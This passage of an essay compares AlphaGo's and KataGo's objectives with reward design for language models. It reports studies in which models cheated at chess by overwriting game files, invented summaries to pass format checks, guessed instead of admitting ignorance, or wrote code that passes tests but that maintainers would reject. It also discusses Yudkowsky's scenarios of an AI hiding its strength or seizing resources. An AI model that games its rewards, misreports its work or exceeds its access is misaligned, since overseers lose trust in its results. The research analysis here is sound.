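If the center stayed at zero, the curve would flatten for large leads, as the win probability does. For a player 40 points ahead, keeping two more points would add only about 0.006. KataGo therefore moves the center at the start of each search to the score it currently expects. The same two points then add about 0.033, whether the player is ahead, behind or level. Dynamic komi also adjusts to the expected score, but by changing which results count as wins. KataGo still uses the real komi to calculate the chance of winning.

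The final score is uncertain during a game, so KataGo's network estimates the average and spread of the possible scores. The program then averages the score utility over a bell curve with that average and spread. Because the utility is an arctangent function, which flattens out at large margins, an unlikely 60-point loss has less influence on the result than it would on the average score.

### Which slack moves KataGo should still play

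Wu lowered c from 0.5 to 0.4 after the first two days of KataGo's 19-day training run. At 0.4, two points near the center add about 0.027 to utility. One percentage point of win probability adds 0.02, so KataGo would accept a drop of about 1.3 percentage points in win probability to save two points of margin.

That is enough to break most ties. In the earlier example, the wasteful move had a prior of 0.6 and the point-saving move 0.2. With KataGo's exploration constant of 1.1 and 10,000 simulations, the point-saving move needs an advantage of about 0.009 to get as many visits as the wasteful one, and the score utility gives it three times that.

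KataGo should still give up points when doing so makes a win sufficiently more likely. In the earlier example, the sharp move has an expected margin of 8 points and an 84% chance of winning, while the safe move has 4 points and 98%. The safe move gains 0.27 in winning utility and loses only about 0.05 in score utility, so KataGo prefers it.

These calculations match what the explanation of AlphaGo's play predicts. But Wu doesn't report how many slack moves the program played before and after the change, so the direct evidence comes from SAI.

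In principle, the score utility must sometimes lead KataGo to choose a move that is less likely to win. Suppose a losing player can take a gamble that raises the chance of winning from 1% to 3% but loses four more points on average. The gamble gains 0.04 in winning utility and loses about 0.05 in score utility, so KataGo would reject it and lose by less. Similarly, a player who is far ahead might take a small risk of losing to gain a few extra points.

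Wu didn't train a version of KataGo without the score utility for comparison, so his paper doesn't show how much the score utility weakens the program. KataGo still became very strong. It won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's recreation of AlphaZero, when both programs searched the same number of positions. Wu estimates that training KataGo took about a fiftieth as much computation as training ELF OpenGo.

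Part of that efficiency came from training the network to predict points, which is separate from rewarding the program for winning them. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and the owner of each point on the board. When Wu removed these predictions, the program needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. His explanation is that the result of a lost game doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. If the network predicted that its side would own a corner and the opponent took it, the ownership prediction has an error at exactly those points. AlphaGo could have learned to make the same predictions and still played only to win.

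Wu also stopped KataGo from resigning in its training games, so every game produced a final score. The network could still learn from hopeless positions because its objective included points, which made some moves better than others even when the game was lost.

### Points in competition and study

The July 2026 match against Shin Jinseo shows why a program that is far behind needs to value points. KataGo started the deciding game with about a 1% chance of winning. Gaining a few points barely changes a chance that low, so a program that maximized only its chance of winning would have little incentive to reduce the deficit. KataGo's score utility still rewards reducing it, but could also have made KataGo slightly less likely to take risks. This is speculative, because the match settings may have differed from those in the 2020 paper.

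When Wu wrote his paper, the Chinese program Golaxy also appeared to predict scores, but he knew of no published description of its methods. A program that displays a score may still choose its moves by win probability alone and calculate the score only for the people watching.

For people who study with a program, the score is useful either way. A change in win probability is a poor measure of how bad a mistake was, because it depends heavily on the state of the game. On the S-shaped curve with β = 2, giving up one point of the board lowers the win probability by 68 percentage points when the lead is 0.5 and by 0.01 when it is 6.5, although the score margin changes by two points in both cases.

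A program that plays for points lets students practice the endgame from positions that are already won or lost. Morandin and colleagues had this use in mind for SAI, since such a program can show its opponent the best endgame moves even when it is winning. Handicaps are also easier to adjust. A student can start with a bonus of 10 points against the program and give up a point or two after each win, much as SAI did against Oh.

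KataGo's ownership predictions can also show where a player lost points. If a player expected to hold the lower side and KataGo predicts that the opponent will own most of it, the player knows where to look for the mistake. Wu trained KataGo on unusual komi values, handicap positions and positions after poor moves by both sides, partly so that it could analyze amateur games, which are often very different from the games strong programs play against themselves.

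Point estimates can mislead students too. A player who makes the safe move in the earlier example will see a loss of four points, although the move raised the chance of winning from 84% to 98%. A student who tries to correct every lost point would learn to avoid such moves. Players have to check the win probability as well to tell a good safe move from a wasted point.

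## What the case shows about objectives and machine behaviour

A program has no built-in reason to protect something its designers leave out of its objective. AlphaGo gave up extra points when that made a win more certain, and did not protect them when they made no difference to its chance of winning. SAI's larger margins suggest that the objective caused this behaviour.

A program can pursue something its objective omits when doing so helps it meet that objective. While the outcome of a game was in doubt, extra points made a win more likely, so AlphaGo played for them much as a person would.

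In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a way to tell when an omission matters. They compare a proxy, the reward the program maximizes, with the true reward, which measures what the designers want. They call the proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They conclude that it is not always safe to leave terms out of the proxy or to ignore fine distinctions between roughly equal outcomes.

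AlphaGo's reward leaves out the margin and treats all wins as equal. Here are two invented programs, scored by AlphaGo's reward and by KataGo's combined utility (with c = 0.5 and the curve centered at zero):

| | Program X | Program Y |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 97% | 98% |
| Margin of every win and loss | 10 points | 0.5 points |
| AlphaGo's average reward | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| KataGo's average utility | 1.08 | 0.97 |

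A change in play can raise AlphaGo's reward, which counts only wins, while lowering KataGo's utility, which also counts points. AlphaGo's reward is therefore a hackable proxy for anyone who wants points as well as wins. DeepMind wanted only wins, so for DeepMind the proxy and the true reward were the same.

### Language models with pass-or-fail rewards

Developers now train many language models with rewards that resemble AlphaGo's. A model answers a math question or writes some code, and a checking program gives it a reward of 1 if the answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on how sure the model was or how readable the code is.

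In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues tested how this affects calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. They trained a small open model on 20,000 questions, many with key passages removed so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

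| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward that includes calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration improved on similar questions even with the pass-or-fail reward, probably because the model was right more often, though still overconfident. On the other sets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration got worse. During pass-or-fail training, the model's output included no confidence estimate, so the reward couldn't correct its overconfidence. This is the closest match to AlphaGo giving up spare points.

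The reward does favor guessing. A model that admits it doesn't know gets 0, the same as for a wrong answer, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) makes the same criticism of these rewards. A model trained on them gives up useful admissions of ignorance for more reward, much as AlphaGo gave up points to make a win more certain.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found this drop in unanswered questions in every model family it compared. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 factual questions unanswered, and DeepSeek-R1, which adds reinforcement learning, left 81. But R1 was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.32 compared with V3's 0.50. For a smaller model from the Qwen family, unanswered questions fell from 1,136 to 103 and the error rose from 0.60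 to 0.68. A version of the Qwen model that had only learned to imitate R1's answers changed by about as much. So training with rewards isn't the only way to get these effects, although the imitating model may have picked up habits that R1 learned from its rewards.

Damani and colleagues' repair was to ask the model for a confidence q and change the reward to:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best q is p, and the average reward is then p². A 10% guess earns 0.01 with honest confidence and −0.8 if the model claims to be certain. Since p² rises with p, the model also still does best by giving its most likely answer.

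Other ways of rewarding confidence can favour deliberately wrong answers. If the squared penalty is replaced with a logarithmic one, another standard choice, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model scores higher by answering wrongly whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found a similar effect in practice, with badly designed confidence rewards reducing accuracy, mostly on the harder questions.

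Code has the same problem, since tests check what a program does and not whether anyone would want to maintain it. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written changes that had been accepted. Poor code quality was one reason, but some changes broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

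METR studied tests used to grade code, not to train models, so its results don't show that the reward caused the bad code. The results cover only models from 2024 and 2025. One comparison is some evidence against this cause, since most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, which the tests don't measure, but METR doesn't say what Anthropic rewarded in training.

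Rewarding a model only for code quality is worse than rewarding it only for passing tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, describes models that learned to produce empty code or comments because an automatic checker finds no faults in such output. Go programs that maximized the raw score had a similar problem. Quality works best as a goal alongside passing tests, and score works best alongside winning.

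Language models neglect unrewarded qualities, but less consistently than AlphaGo neglected points. They start out by imitating human text, and developers often combine several rewards, so a quality that one reward ignores may survive because of the imitation or another reward. Neglect also matters more in language models, because their users want honest confidence and readable code, whereas nobody at DeepMind needed the extra points.

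### Misreading competence and intent

The professionals who took AlphaGo's slack moves for weakness in 2016 assumed it was playing to maximize points. The same kind of assumption can also lead people to misread what a program is doing, as when a reporter at Wuzhen thought AlphaGo might be deliberately controlling the margin.

In 2016, Yudkowsky considered a more worrying version of this behaviour, in which a program hides its strength. From the outside, such a program would look the way AlphaGo did, not seeming dangerously strong until it happened to win at the end. He thought AlphaGo probably wasn't hiding anything, because it probably had no model of people to deceive.

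Irpan complained that commentators called AlphaGo calm, collected or aggressive, as if it were a person. He admitted that he did this too, because describing the simulations every time is tiring, but he thought such words made people overestimate AI and misunderstand how it works.

However, an observer can know a program's objective and still misjudge how well it is playing. Irpan and Yudkowsky both knew that AlphaGo ignored the margin, but after game two both were too quick to assume that its strange moves were good. AlphaGo had the same objective in game four, and its moves were terrible.

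Irpan wrote down a question that this game prompted at the press conference. A journalist said that experts had found many of AlphaGo's moves senseless but hesitated to call them mistakes. The journalist asked what would happen if a medical AI recommended something that looked wrong to doctors, and nobody questioned it because they assumed it had taken more into account than they had.

The experts had reason to hesitate. Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* notes that commentators had wondered about AlphaGo's unusual moves throughout the match, and that most of those moves were not mistakes. Move 79 of this game, however, was a mistake.

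Hassabis answered that AlphaGo was a prototype, not even an alpha version, and that DeepMind was playing the match partly to test it. He said that Go was a game, while software for healthcare would need stringent testing, like any other software.

Testing is a reasonable way to make errors rarer, but a doctor still can't tell from it whether a particular strange recommendation is an error. Testing may even make that harder to judge, because people become less willing to overrule a system the more often it turns out to be right.

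The system's own confidence helps people judge how well it is doing, but only up to a point. *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016) quotes Hassabis saying after game two that AlphaGo's estimate of how it is doing is "not always correct". In game four, that estimate stayed high for several moves after AlphaGo's mistake at move 79. Go players found out within hours who had won and could later check the moves with stronger programs, whereas a doctor may never learn what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment.

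### Odd moves and specification gaming

AlphaGo's slack moves were consistent with what DeepMind had asked for, though they looked odd. This separates them from specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot got the reward by flipping the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

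An unexpected action is specification gaming only if its outcome is also unwanted. When AlphaGo won by half a point, DeepMind got its win. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines gaming as an action that scores highly and that the developers or users didn't intend. That might seem to include slack moves, since nobody at DeepMind planned for AlphaGo to waste points. But move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol was also unplanned, and Krakovna and colleagues use it as their example of a desirable surprise.

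Whether giving up points is a fault also depends on who is using the program. A teacher who used AlphaGo for endgame lessons would have reason to complain, because it could win every game while showing students moves that lose points. Krakovna and colleagues say that desirable and undesirable surprises lie on a spectrum, and that they have no objective way to separate the two.

An experiment with chess is a much clearer case of gaming. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that Palisade Research, an AI research group, told several language models to win as Black against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The models entered their moves through a command line, which also let them run other commands on the computer. Many of them cheated by using Stockfish to choose their moves or by overwriting the game's files. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 were quick to do this. GPT-4o and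 Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it when the researchers prompted them.

These models had been told to win, which was also AlphaGo's goal. But altering a file isn't winning at chess in the sense the researchers meant, while AlphaGo's half-point win over Ke Jie was a real win at Go. AlphaGo also couldn't cheat, because it could only choose a legal move or resign. DeepMind therefore didn't need to put "play by the rules" into the objective, and AlphaGo's record doesn't show whether a program whose only objective is to win would follow rules it could break.

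The chess models were also told to win, rather than rewarded in training for winning, so their tendency to cheat must have come from somewhere else. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have some evidence that reinforcement learning contributes. They built eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model had to summarize several articles, but one file was empty, and the automatic check covered only the format of each answer. Some models invented a summary of the missing article.

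The researchers then compared four pairs of open models, before and after reinforcement learning that included math and coding problems with checkable answers. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%, and the increase was much larger in coding situations than in others. Part of the increase reflects improved ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to cheat. Telling a model explicitly not to exploit the situation reduced the gaming substantially but didn't stop it.

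### Would a powerful AI leave us the spare points?

AlphaGo's endgames have also come up in an argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues against the idea that such systems would leave Earth alone because the Solar System has plenty of other resources. Earth receives only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which he could easily afford but wouldn't necessarily pay.

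The argument assumes an AI that tries to take all the sunlight. One of Yudkowsky's examples is Stockfish, which fights for every pawn unless giving one up sets a trap. He grants that one could imagine a version that lets you have a pawn or two once it is certain to win, but says it wouldn't be simpler to build. He thinks Stockfish's tenacity comes from a general search for ways to win.

One reader replied with the example of AlphaGo, citing Redmond's observation that it let its lead shrink in the endgame. This is a good counterexample to the claim about simplicity, because AlphaGo's win-or-loss reward is about as simple as a reward can be, yet it produced a player that was stronger than any person and still gave away spare points. KataGo needed additional mechanisms to keep those points.

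Chess pawns are also a poor test of whether a program takes more than it needs to win. An extra pawn can decide a game much later by becoming a queen, so a program built only to win usually has a reason to keep it. A point of settled territory at the end of a game of Go has no such later use.

AlphaGo shows that a very capable program won't necessarily take all the resources it can get. If it can fully achieve its goal, more resources eventually stop helping. But several features of AlphaGo's play make this less reassuring.

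AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, and when it was ahead, the safest moves happened to give up points. In the real world, an AI with a similar all-or-nothing goal might instead take extra resources, or get rid of people who could interfere, to make success slightly more certain.

AlphaGo also didn't give Ke Jie or Lee Sedol the spare points out of generosity. With a different prior, it might have kept them. Similarly, an AI that didn't care about Earth's sunlight might leave it or use it, depending on some equally arbitrary detail.

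The same goes for how small the loss is. In the earlier worked example, the search couldn't act on differences in win probability below 0.4 percentage points, and Earth's share of sunlight is about nine million times smaller than that. A system as imprecise as AlphaGo might never detect the loss from leaving Earth its sunlight, but it wouldn't detect the gain from taking it either.

This fits the narrow point Yudkowsky says he was making, that the size of the Solar System doesn't protect us unless the AI's goals include sparing us. AlphaGo's goal included nothing about its opponent's welfare. In his 2016 essay, Yudkowsky had already drawn a less reassuring lesson from the fact that AlphaGo didn't try to maximize its margin, which was that a program may pass up visible gains early on because it doesn't need them yet. His example was an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible,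 but which makes none until it controls all the matter around it.

Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight also makes arguments that AlphaGo's endgames don't bear on. He expects companies to replace any easygoing AI with a harder-working one, because the harder-working one would be more profitable. He also expects an advanced AI's goals to have many parts, at least one of which could always be better satisfied with a little more energy. KataGo gives the commercial argument some support, since Wu made it value points partly to make it more useful to people.

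The comparison with Go is weakest for goals that have no end. AlphaGo's goal was complete when the game finished, and extra points were useless to it after that. An AI with an endless goal could always find another use for extra energy.
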